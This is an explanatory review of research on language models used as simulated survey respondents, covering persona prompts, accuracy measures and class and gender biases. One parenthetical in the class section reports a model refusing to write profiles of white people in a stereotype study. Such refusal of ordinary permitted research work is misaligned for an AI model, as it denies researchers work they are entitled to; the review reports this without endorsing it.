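# Class, gender and cultural bias in populations simulated by language models

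## What is a simulated respondent, and how is its accuracy judged?

A simulated respondent is a language model answering a survey in the role of a described person. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A researcher writes a description of someone, adds a survey question, and records the model's reply. The description is called the persona prompt and is usually a list of demographic facts. Simulated respondents are also called "synthetic respondents", and a set of them is called a "silicon sample".

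Researchers use simulated respondents to test questionnaires before fielding them and to fill in answers when a survey reached too few people from some groups. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that some researchers use them to replace surveys altogether. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), product teams consult them to decide which features to build, and marketers test messages on them. Simulations appeal mostly because they take minutes, whereas fielding a survey can take months and cost thousands of dollars.

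### One respondent, then a thousand

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) includes a complete example. The profile describes a 29-year-old white man with a high school education who feels "extremely good" when he sees the American flag. He talks about politics with family and friends, is somewhat interested in it, calls himself a strong Republican, and voted for Donald Trump in 2016. The prompt presents these facts as a mock interview of questions and short answers. It ends with an unanswered yes-or-no question about whether he ever attends religious services. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continues the text with "yes".

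Prompts for today's chat models are plainer. Chen and colleagues list a person's age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party, then instruct the model to predict from this profile alone how the person would answer. One question asks how much confidence the person has in the people running banks and financial institutions. The options are (A) a great deal, (B) only some, and (C) hardly any. The model must reply with a single letter, which a program records.

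To simulate a poll, the researcher repeats the step with a thousand profiles, each in a new request. If 200 replies are A, 550 are B and 250 are C, the result is 20 percent A, 55 percent B and 25 percent C.

The mix of profiles matters as much as the replies. Argyle and colleagues took theirs from real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, and justified this choice formally. If B is a person's background and V is their vote, the overall vote is the sum of P(V given B) × P(B) over all backgrounds. The model supplies only P(V given B). The survey supplies P(B), how common each background is, which corrects for internet text over-representing some kinds of people. Other researchers invent the profiles. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) uses one prompt per respondent,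 naming gender, age band, region and education, and draws each attribute separately at random to match known totals. Drawing them separately loses the ties between attributes, such as the tendency of older people to hold fewer degrees.

Researchers can also skip the role-play and ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. Bang and colleagues found that a panel of sixteen simulated individuals did not consistently outperform this direct question. Much of the recent evidence on simulated respondents is actually about these direct estimates.

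### Four ways to make a respondent

The cases above use demographics only. This is the cheapest kind, and the most common.

A more detailed method gives the model a life story that a model also wrote. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, prompted a base model (one without the later training that turns it into a polite assistant) with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 replies. One narrator is in their sixties, has never left the neighbourhood, and remembers going to school hungry. Because a story may not mention race or income, the researchers asked each persona demographic questions several times to estimate the probability of each trait. They then matched stories to real survey participants by multiplying the probabilities of the participant's traits. For example, a story that is 80 percent likely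 to belong to a woman and 50 percent likely to belong to a graduate gets a weight of 0.4 for a female graduate. On three American surveys, the stories matched human answers up to 18 percent better than earlier persona prompts did. *Anamnesis* (2026) turns the method into an open-source platform. The model still invents the extra detail, so a story about growing up poor reflects whatever the model has learned about poverty, and no poor person has checked it.

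A "digital twin" is a simulated respondent based on a real person rather than an invented one. The prompt contains that person's earlier survey answers or an interview with them, and the model predicts the missing answers.

The fourth approach changes the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on survey results. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,229 questions. A typical training item names a group (people living in the American South), asks how likely it is these days that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man, and gives the share of real Southerners who chose each option. Training penalises the model most heavily when it gives a low probability to an answer that many people gave. On questions from a survey left out of the training, the error of Llama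 3 70B fell from 0.160 to 0.096. For comparison, an even split across the options had an error of 0.208, and a fresh sample of humans had an error of 0.033. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a newer European model that learned from more than 12 million published group results and predicts how far a group departs from its national figure. Fine-tuned models of this sort simulate the answers of groups rather than of particular people.

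### Where the idea came from

Argyle and colleagues (*Political Analysis*, 2023) proposed that a language model contains many biases rather than one, and that the right description of a person can elicit the matching bias. They named this property "algorithmic fidelity" and looked for it in three studies. In one, GPT-3 listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans, as real partisans had done, and 2,873 people judged whether the lists were written by humans without knowing the source. They judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists to be human-written.

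The vote study drew most of the attention. The researchers wrote a first-person profile for each participant in three election surveys, then recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name.

| Election | Republican candidate | Share in the human survey | GPT-3's average | Individual votes that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Romney | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
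| 2016 | Trump | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | Trump | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

Much of this high agreement comes from including the person's party and political ideology in the profile. Among strong partisans, 97 percent of votes matched in every election. Among pure independents, the figure was 59, 62 and 53 percent in successive elections, the last hardly better than chance. The profile also left out education, income and occupation, so the study that made the method famous could not show whether GPT-3 captured class differences.

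The remaining study gave GPT-3 eleven answers from each participant and had it supply a twelfth. The associations between pairs of answers, such as churchgoing and voting Republican, were similar in strength to those in the human data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reuses this design with 500 of the same participants.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) examined whose views a model gives when nobody assigns it a role. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. Every group was closer to the overall population than any model was. The typical gap between a model and the public was similar to the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. When prompted to answer 500 contentious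 questions as members of 22 of the groups, most models moved somewhat closer to the assigned group, but the models still matched some groups better than others. The newest model, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, so a thousand respondents simulated with it would be nearly unanimous even on questions that divide real people evenly.

The numbers in both papers are out of date, since developers replaced all of these models years ago. Researchers still use the papers' method, in which they take profiles from a real survey and compare the simulated replies with the real answers group by group.

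### The surveys on the human side

Four sources supply most of the human answers.

- The General Social Survey covers American adults. NORC, the research organisation that runs it, launched it in 1972 as an in-person survey and has fielded it every second year since 1994.
- The World Values Survey asks about religion, trust, work and morality around the world; Chen and colleagues use answers from 63 countries in its seventh wave.
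- The European Social Survey measures attitudes across European countries.
- Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel is a standing panel of randomly selected American adults, with each round devoted to a topic. Santurkar, Moon and Suh and their colleagues all drew on it.

### Three separate tests

"Accurate" can mean that a simulation reproduces the population's answers, predicts individuals' answers, or gets the differences between groups right. A simulation can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

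Suppose 60 percent of adults answer yes to a question, 62 percent of men and 58 percent of women, with equal numbers of each. A simulation in which 80 percent of men and 40 percent of women answer yes also reports 60 percent overall, but it widens the gap between men and women from 4 points to 40. A second simulation assigns yes to a random 60 percent of the profiles. Its total is also right, but its answers match the real person's only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A third simulation answers yes for everybody. It is right about 60 percent of individuals, more than the random one, but it reports that 100 percent of adults answer yes.

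Chen and colleagues ran all three tests on the same four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama 3, all some way behind the current ones) and found roughly this pattern. When the models gave probabilities instead of single answers, their overall distributions on the General Social Survey came very close to the human ones. This is the easiest of the three tests, so a vendor who reports only the overall match leaves out the two harder ones. None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than a simple table of what people with the same demographics usually answer. The models also made the gaps between groups too wide. When Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, its median gap was 2.3 times the real one. A related measure, the share explained by group, is the proportion of all variation in answers that lies between groups.

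### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The commonest yardstick for the population test is total variation distance. For real shares *p* and simulated shares *q* over the answer options,

$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Say humans split 50/30/20 over three options and the model splits 70/25/5. The differences are 20, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 40, and half of that is 20. In plain terms, 20 percent of the simulated answers would have to move to another option before the two polls agreed. (The halving is there because every misplaced answer counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus.)

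Total variation does not depend on the order of the options. If every human answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" are both 100 points away, the maximum. Santurkar and colleagues therefore preferred the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale each answer has to move. In the example, answers must move 0.35 steps on average. A model that split 70/10/20 would have the same total variation from the humans, 20 points, but its answers would have to move only 0.20 steps on average.

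One way to judge a 20-point gap is to compare it with the gap left by a guess that uses no knowledge. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) do this in *SimBench*, a collection of 20 datasets for testing simulations, where a score of 100 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than an even split over the options. In the example, an even split of 33/33/33 is 16.7 points from the human answers. The model is 20 points away, so it would score minus 20 on this question alone. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, of which ten averaged below zero and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8.

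Bang and colleagues express a simulator's error as a number of respondents, which is easier to picture. A random sample of *n* people has an expected squared error, summed over the options, of V/*n*, where V is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*). A simulator is "worth" *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. In the example, V is 0.62 and the model's squared error is 0.065, so a simulator with that error on average would be worth between nine and ten people.

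By this measure, in December 2026, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents on 961 questions from older surveys. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 23, and GPT-6 Astra second with 21. On 250 poll questions asked after all the models had finished training, the range was 7 to 49. On the older questions, guessing an even split across the answers is worth 4 respondents, and using another population's real answer to the same question is worth 10, more than any of the small open models managed. So the best models predict public opinion about as well as a poll of a few dozen random people. Their accuracy varies widely between questions, and the worst tenth of the questions accounts for half of the best model's squared error.

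On 21 General Social Survey questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. Bang and colleagues suspect that the published results were in the model's training data. The same doubt applies to any good score for reproducing that survey's totals, including scores on older benchmarks.

### Why individual accuracy needs a baseline

A company may report that its simulated people give the same answer as their real counterparts 60 percent of the time. On its own, this figure is almost useless for judging the simulation, because many survey questions have one popular answer and always choosing it will often be right.

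*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides this comparison for 1,052 Americans and 150 General Social Survey questions. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5. Random guessing was right 35 percent of the time. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time, and the model with a demographic profile was right 60.4 percent of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the participants repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. The useful range of accuracy is therefore about 59 to 80 percent, and a strong recent model given a demographic profile got roughly a twentieth of the way up it.

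A stricter comparison is the demographic baseline, which uses real data to predict that a person will answer as people with the same demographics usually do. Chen and colleagues built theirs from half of the human respondents and tested it on the other half. For each American, it looks up the most common answer among people of the same degree, race, sex and political views. If there are fewer than twenty such people, it uses degree and race alone, and after that the whole sample. This lookup table was right 58.9 percent of the time, and the best of the four language models tied with it. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2 percent using the same facts the models had. On the World Values Survey, where many questions use a ten-point scale, the table scored 38.8 percent, while the models scored 17 to 25 percent when they had to give a single answer.

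Demographic profiles reach their limit of accuracy early because people with identical demographics disagree, so no prediction based only on the profile can be right about all of them. The table can replace a model only when there are real answers to the question being studied, and simulations are most tempting when nobody has asked that question yet.

Accuracy on differences between groups needs its own baseline. Imam tested whether each method could predict the direction of 382 differences between a European group and its national average, all too large to be sampling noise. A statistical model that used only how each group had differed from the national average on earlier questions was right 76.8 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given a few examples in the prompt, were right 82.9 and 80.9 percent of the time. Imam's own fine-tuned model scored 84.3 percent, which is too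 close to the Claude models to rank. Imam founded the company that sells this model and has released neither its weights nor its training data, so it is safer to rely on the comparison between the off-the-shelf Claude models and the statistical model, in which the Claude models were more accurate by four to six percentage points.

### How surveys record class

Class is the hardest attribute in a persona prompt to define. Researchers usually speak of socioeconomic position, which is a person's place in society by income, education, occupation or the class they say they belong to. *Issues to Consider When Measuring and Applying Socioeconomic Position Quantitatively* calls the first three the classical indicators and notes that what counts as a high or low position varies between societies and over time.

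Surveys record education, income and occupation differently. Education is the easiest to record because people name their highest qualification, nearly everybody answers, and the answer rarely changes after early adulthood. Income is normally recorded in bands, which in Pew's data run from under $30,000 a year to $100,000 or more. *The importance of material deprivation in type 2 diabetes incidence*, a Dutch study, offered 19 bands of monthly household income, took the middle of the chosen band and divided it by the square root of the household's size, so that €3,000 shared by four people counts as €1,500 each. For occupation, respondents described their job in their own words, and a trained coder matched the description to an international list. Researchers must then decide how to group jobs into classes. *Inequalities in health* lists several rival schemes, including a British one that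 ranks occupations by prestige and the Erikson–Goldthorpe scheme, which sorts them by the type of employment contract and how independently people work, without ranking them.

People often rank high on one indicator and low on another. A graduate in a badly paid job ranks high on education but low on income, and a retired electrician may own a house that a young lawyer cannot afford. Persona prompts seldom include enough information to distinguish such people. Chen and colleagues' American profiles include a degree but no income or occupation, and education is also the only class indicator in the four-attribute profiles in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*. Studies that use such profiles to report how well a model represents the working class have usually tested how well it represents people without degrees.

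## Do models misstate the views of poorer and less educated people?

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), which appeared in December, is the widest recent test of simulated groups. Ratto used persona prompts to make three leading models answer for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, then compared the replies with the same groups' real answers in ten high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values.

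Across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They were also inaccurate in general. Ratto would have come closer to the groups' real answers by giving every group the average answer of the whole survey.

The survey average is hard to beat as a prediction for each group because it never exaggerates the differences between groups. Suppose a third of adults have no degree, 40 percent of them agree with a statement, and 25 percent of everyone else agrees. The survey average is then 30 percent, which is 10 points off for people without degrees and 5 points off for the rest. A model that reports 55 and 20 percent correctly shows more agreement among people without degrees, but it is 15 and 5 points off, so it is less accurate overall. Yet the average contains no information about how the groups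 differ, which is usually the reason for simulating them.

In Ratto's results, the models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and shrank them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differ most. These results suggest that the models did not lose to the average merely by overstating differences they had otherwise got right. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports the same weakness. The survey-wide average matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 test configurations. The models' median accuracy score was 0.832, while the survey-wide average scored between 0.848 and 0.915, depending on the question. On a separate score for recovering the differences between groups, the models' median was 0.060. Thirty configurations received an overall score of zero because their pattern of differences had no positive correlation with the real one.

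### Are poorer people just harder to predict?

A model may be less accurate for one group because that group is harder to predict. If people without degrees disagree with each other more than graduates do, any method will predict them less well. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) adjusts for this by dividing a Llama model's accuracy for each group by the accuracy of a random forest, a standard statistical method, fitted to the same survey data. The model's score is then not lowered for a group that is hard for both methods to predict.

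After this adjustment, the Llama model was still less accurate for less educated people in both Chile and the United States, although the effect was much weaker in the United States. Accuracy fell with social class in Chile but was about the same across classes in the United States. Kim and Lee (2024), who had a model extend real respondents' answers, also found lower accuracy for Americans of low socioeconomic position. The evidence is thus more consistent for a disadvantage by education than for one by income or class, though Ratto's newer and much broader test found both.

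### Who appears when a model invents a population

If researchers use a model to invent the people they simulate, the model also determines how many of them are labourers, graduates or managers. The simulated population can therefore leave out poorer people before anyone asks it a question.

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families write social roles for members of simulated chatrooms. They collected 1,100 roles from most of the models and sorted them by the International Standard Classification of Occupations. Farm workers and "elementary" workers, such as cleaners and labourers, make up 40.2 percent of workers worldwide. Their share of the invented roles ranged from 0.7 percent for DeepSeek Chat to 6.4 percent for InstructGPT. Professionals make up 10.4 percent of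 workers worldwide, but 26.6 percent of DeepSeek Reasoner's roles and 62.2 percent of Llama 4's.

The invented roles resemble the occupations mentioned in books more than those of the actual workforce. When Bian and colleagues counted occupations in the Google Books collection, professionals accounted for 52.2 percent of the mentions, managers for 13.6 percent, and farm and elementary workers for 1.7 percent. The comparison with the global workforce is somewhat unfair, since many of the world's farm workers live in poor countries and a realistic chatroom of Americans would include far fewer of them. But farm and elementary workers would still make up more than 0.7 percent of that chatroom, because rich countries also have cleaners, packers and kitchen helpers.

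In *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the early free version of ChatGPT, to draw random people from the American population of 2020. They collected 200 people at a time and repeated the draw thirty times. The average age was right and the share of women was nearly right, but the samples had too few people with a high school education or less, too many graduates, and too few people at both ends of the income scale.

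| Group | Real share | Share in the invented population |
|---|---|---|
| Farm and elementary workers (world) | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4%, eight models |
| Professionals (world) | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2%, eight models |
| High school education or less (US) | 38.9% | 23.5%, one GPT-3.5 sample |
| Income under $15,000 (US) | 9.9% | 3.0%, one GPT-3.5 sample |

The table leaves out the higher American incomes because the census shares that Zhou and colleagues report for the ten income bands add up to only 78.5 percent, so some must be wrong.

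When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly for population shares, it gave the correct ones. For example, it consistently put the Black share at 12.1 to 12.4 percent, yet Black people made up 21 percent of one of its samples. A model that can state the correct shares may therefore still produce an unrepresentative sample. GPT-4 performed about as well or worse. Both models are long out of date, so the experiment now matters mainly as an early demonstration of the problem.

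Models also assign a class to people whose class the prompt leaves open. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models of the 2024 generation to write profiles of individuals. Some prompts stated the person's race, and others only gave a name typical of people of that race. With names alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 12 percent of the Black people lower-class, 4 percent of the white people, and nobody else. When the prompt stated the race, the same model made 42 percent of the Black people upper-class, compared with 8 percent of the Asian people and of those with no stated race. (It refused to write any profiles of white people in this condition.)

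When race was stated, Command R+ made 90 percent of white people upper-class, while Llama 3.1 70B made nearly everyone middle-class. GPT-4o mini made 38 percent of Hispanic people and 14 percent of Black people lower-class. Most of these groups had only fifty profiles, so the 12 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is six people and could easily be noise. The gap between Command R+ and Llama is far too large to be noise. A researcher who adds a first name to make a persona more lifelike may therefore also change the persona's class, and the direction of the change depends on the model.

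Researchers avoid this problem when they take their profiles from a real survey, as Argyle and colleagues did, but the answers still come from the model.

### What models answer on behalf of poor people

In Ratto's test, the models erased differences that the surveys had found between groups on specific questions about access to services and other lived experience. On other questions, the models widened the differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. Errors about access to services could do the most direct harm. Suppose 30 percent of poor people and 5 percent of rich people have put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. A health department relying on a model that reports 10 percent for both groups would miss the problem, even if the model's figure for the whole population were about right.

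Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) seem to report the opposite in *Necessary for What?*. Their models kept differences in savings and debts but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. But the two tests gave the models different information. Ratto's personas described groups, while Wang, Shan and Ku's prompts included eight of a real person's answers to other questions. Such answers can reveal money troubles more clearly than an income band does, which may explain why the models kept differences in circumstances in this test but not in Ratto's.

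The most detailed figures on redistribution are again old. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 personas with demographic details and asked them two questions from the World Values Survey, each answered on a ten-point scale. The first asks whether incomes should be more equal or whether there should be greater incentives for individual effort. Real Americans averaged 4.94 and simulated ones 5.83, which is closer to the side of effort. The second asks whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people. Real Americans averaged 5.56 and simulated ones 5.42, which is slightly more favourable to government. A model that had simply absorbed the economic views of the rich would probably err towards individual effort and responsibility on both questions, but GPT-3.5 did so only on the first.

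GPT-3.5's larger error was in how widely the answers were spread. On the question about equal incomes, the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 2.84 among real people and 1.25 among simulated ones. Real answers clustered in the middle and at both extremes, while GPT-3.5's formed a bell curve around the middle. The simulated sample therefore included almost no one who wanted incomes made much more equal or much less equal. Zhou and colleagues report results only for the whole sample, so we can't tell whether the model was worse at answering for the poor than for the rich.

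GPT-3.5 also answered four questions about gender roles using the same personas, and the results were similarly inconsistent. On average, its answers showed more disagreement than real Americans' answers that children suffer when their mother works (by 0.11 points) and that a woman out-earning her husband causes trouble (by 0.44 points). They showed slightly less disagreement that men make better political leaders (by 0.04 points) and better business executives (by 0.16 points). On all four questions, nearly all the replies fell into the category that humans chose most often.

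Few studies tell the model which class a person says they belong to. *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) did so for personas in Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. Each prompt gave the persona's age, sex, country, education and self-described class. Six models then answered fifteen World Values Survey questions on topics such as going without food or medicine, satisfaction with household finances, and whether the state should tax the rich to subsidise the poor. In 94.4 percent of the 90 comparisons, the model's average differed from the human average by more than chance would explain.

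A significance test does not measure how large the errors were, so Ivetta and colleagues also compared the models with small samples of real people. The average answer of two randomly chosen people was closer to the population's average than the models' average was in 60.8 percent of cases. With sixteen people, the figure was above 86 percent. Even samples from a single narrow group, such as three upper-class people who had only finished primary school, usually did better than the models. The overall averages were therefore unreliable even though the models had been told each person's class. The study does not separate its results by class, so it does not show whether working-class personas were less accurate than middle-class ones.

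### Education, income, occupation or self-described class?

A persona prompt can indicate class in any of these four ways, and how much each one shifts the answers depends on what else is in the prompt. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. The study built 14,000 simulated respondents from real European Social Survey participants, 500 from each of 28 countries, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer fifteen attitude questions. The personas included personal values, which the survey measures with a standard questionnaire.

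The researchers used a Shapley decomposition to find out which attributes drove the answers. This method adds the attributes to a statistical prediction in every possible order and credits each one with the average improvement it brings. Personal values received more than half of the credit for Gemini and about seven tenths for GPT-5-mini, compared with roughly a third for real people. Country and all the demographic facts, including those about class, received the rest. When a prompt describes somebody's values, these models therefore give too little weight to the person's social circumstances.

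Models weight the remaining attributes differently when one is missing. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the top-ranked attribute, the second-ranked one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Withholding the top three removed about half of the variation the persona had explained, and the models then relied on a few of the remaining attributes. A short demographic profile includes no values and often only a degree to indicate class, so models may give education weight that they would otherwise give to values. This would fit Ratto's finding that models exaggerate educational differences on some questions, although neither study tested the connection.

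Suchecki and Florès also found that the attribute closest in meaning to the question tends to dominate the model's answer. If so, income should strongly affect answers about household bills but hardly affect answers about religion, even where income and religious belief are related among real people.

Among class indicators, education has the clearest evidence of shifting models' answers wrongly. Ratto found both exaggerated differences and lower accuracy for people with less education. For income, lower accuracy is better documented than exaggerated differences. The evidence is weakest for occupation. Ratto grouped people by whether they had work, so the results don't show how a model's answers for an electrician would differ from its answers for an accountant.

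### Do models simply speak for the well-off?

Models may misstate the views of poorer and less educated people because educated people write much of the text that models learn from. Zhou and colleagues summarise an early study by Santurkar and colleagues as finding that models without an assigned role tend to reflect the views of younger and more educated people. The differences between groups can be small. On the study's scale, where 1 means identical opinions, text-davinci-003 scored 0.690 for Americans under 30 and 0.673 for those aged 65 or over.

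A model may be less accurate about poor people because it attributes rich people's views to them or because it exaggerates the views they hold. Suppose 70 percent of poor people and 50 percent of rich people support a higher minimum wage. If a model estimates support among the poor at 50 percent, its estimate matches the views of the rich. If it estimates 90 percent, it exaggerates poor people's support. Both estimates are off by 20 points, so accuracy alone doesn't show which error the model made.

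A study of moral judgements shows how easily the two ideas are confused. Singh, Keshari and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to help write 3,000 short scenarios in which a poor person does something questionable out of need. In one, a mother with no money steals nutritional supplements for her malnourished child, and the model must decide whether she or the pharmacist is in the wrong. GPT-4 sided with the poor person in only 157 of the 3,000 scenarios. *Born With a Silver Spoon?* concluded that most of the seven models tested were unable to empathise with the poor.

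But the poorer annotators in the study were harsher on the poor characters than the richer ones were. The two from families with incomes under $40,000 blamed the poor character in 63.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 53.3 percent for the two from families with incomes above $200,000. A program that always blamed the poor character would therefore agree more often with the poorer annotators, and six of the seven models did. After correction for chance agreement, six of the seven were instead closer to the richer annotators, but the highest score was 0.105, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were hard on the poor characters without matching either pair of annotators much better than chance. The study also had only two annotators from each class, which is too few to represent the views of either.

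*Machine Bias* (Julien Boelaert and colleagues, 2024) most directly challenges the suspicion that models favour the views of privileged people. As Ivetta and colleagues report, it found that models do not consistently favour any demographic group. Their answers to a given question cluster tightly around one position, but the group that position favours varies unpredictably from topic to topic. Models have changed a great deal since then, but Ratto's results from December 2026 also fit poorly with a consistent bias. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different directions on the same question, which should be rare if they had all absorbed the outlook of the same privileged people.

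Models do not always make their largest errors about poor people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center test of digital twins, found that the twins were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults, two groups that differ greatly in income and politics.

The evidence that models are less accurate for poorer and less educated people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they constantly tilt towards the views of the rich. An error that changes direction with the question and the model is harder to correct than a constant tilt, because researchers have to measure it again each time using the answers of real people from the group concerned. They could measure a constant tilt once and shift all the answers back by that amount.

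## How do answers change when the simulated person is a woman or a man?

Gender bias in a simulated respondent can mean three things. The model's answers may resemble those of one gender when the prompt states no gender, they may change too much or too little when it does, and they may be more accurate for one gender than for the other. A model can have one of these faults without the others, but it can also have all three. For example, if a model gives every persona the same answer, and that answer is more common among women, its answers resemble women's, do not change with the stated gender, and are more accurate for women.

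### Default answers

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, put World Values Survey questions to four models without giving them a gender. They chose the sections on social values and ethical norms because women and men differed most there, and compared the models' answers with those of 51,130 women and 45,995 men. For each question, they calculated

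$$\text{LLR} = \log \frac{P(\text{the model's answer} \mid \text{men})}{P(\text{the model's answer} \mid \text{women})}$$

which is zero when the answer is equally common among women and men, and negative when it is commoner among women. All four averages were slightly negative, from −0.014 for Qwen2.5-7B to −0.047 for GPT-4o-mini. Even the larger figure is tiny. It corresponds to an answer that 40 percent of women and about 38 percent of men give. Only GPT-4o-mini's lean was too large to put down to chance, and on questions where women and men differ less, it would probably be weaker still.

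This lean may have little to do with gender. Zhang and colleagues observe that the models tended to give progressive answers, which are also somewhat more common among women worldwide. On abortion, the models' answers were more permissive than those of most women and most men, so a model's answers can be closer to women's than to men's and still be far from both.

A model asked to invent a respondent must also choose the respondent's gender. *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (2025) had four models fill in a questionnaire 200 times each as somebody living in the United States. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 produced mostly women, OLMo 2 produced mostly men, and GPT-4o-mini produced a more even mix. The invented people were otherwise very alike. GPT-4o-mini's respondents were all white, married and aged 25 to 34, and its 200 questionnaires contained only ten distinct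 sets of answers.

### Stating the gender

Real women and men answer most survey questions similarly, so a model can easily overstate the difference. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) measured this on 15 rounds of Pew's American Trends Panel. They asked models to distribute 1,000 imagined people of a given description across the answer options. Among real Americans, the average total variation distance between one gender and the whole population was 0.039, so about 4 percent of women or men would have to change their answer to match the whole population. For GPT-4o-mini, the distance was 0.074. The distance for race was 0.080 in both the real and the simulated data. GPT-4o-mini's answers therefore varied nearly as much by gender as by race, although real answers vary about twice as much by race.

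Some of the excess may be random. In a repeat of one survey round, GPT-4o-mini's answers to identical prompts differed by 0.119 on average, and total variation includes such random differences.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models by changing one fact in the persona at a time, and found a smaller effect of gender. Changing the persona from a non-manager to a manager moved the answers by about half a standard deviation on average, which matched the difference in the human data. In all 37 models, swapping "woman" and "man" moved the answers less than changing the job role or the education did. The swap had a fairly consistent effect in twenty models, but the human data showed no gender difference that would justify it.

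Questions about gender itself can produce the opposite problem, in which a model expresses the same view whoever it is simulating. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, simulated 100 real participants in the World Values Survey on 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. One participant, a man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education, had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. His simulated answer was "strongly disagree", with the explanation that he valued education equally for both.

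Yu and colleagues tried to make such views less fixed by having the model generate several viewpoints before answering. For each fact about the person, such as being male, the model wrote five opinions that somebody with that trait might hold. It then summarised where the opinions agreed and conflicted, and answered the question with the summaries in the prompt. This made the answers more varied, but the effect on accuracy was mixed for the gender questions.

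| Model | Exact matches, asked directly | Exact matches, viewpoints first | Distance from real answers, asked directly | Distance from real answers, viewpoints first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 30% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 40% | 36% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Llama 4 | 33% | 40% | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The distances are Wasserstein distances, so lower is better. Telling Llama 4 to reason step by step, without the viewpoints, also raised its exact matches, to 42 percent, so its improvement did not depend on the viewpoints. On politics, the viewpoints left the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 unchanged and reduced Llama 4's from 35 to 29 percent.

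The method failed partly because the models produced few different viewpoints. On half of the questions, all their opinions favored the same side, regardless of the person's demographics. When the opinions conflicted, the models weighed them badly. In the university example, one opinion written for men was that boys benefit more from a degree because of what society expects of them, yet the simulated man still disagreed with the statement. Sex also affected attitudes less than the other traits did. Attitudes differed noticeably in 56 percent of comparisons between men and women, compared with 72 percent of comparisons between countries of birth.

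### Risk, pay and housework

Economists have measured gender differences in risk-taking many times, so risk is a useful test of simulations. *Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (2025) cites a review of these experiments by Croson and Gneezy, who concluded that women are generally more risk-averse than men but that the difference largely disappears among professionals. A faithful simulation should therefore show a gap in the general population and little or none among professionals such as fund managers.

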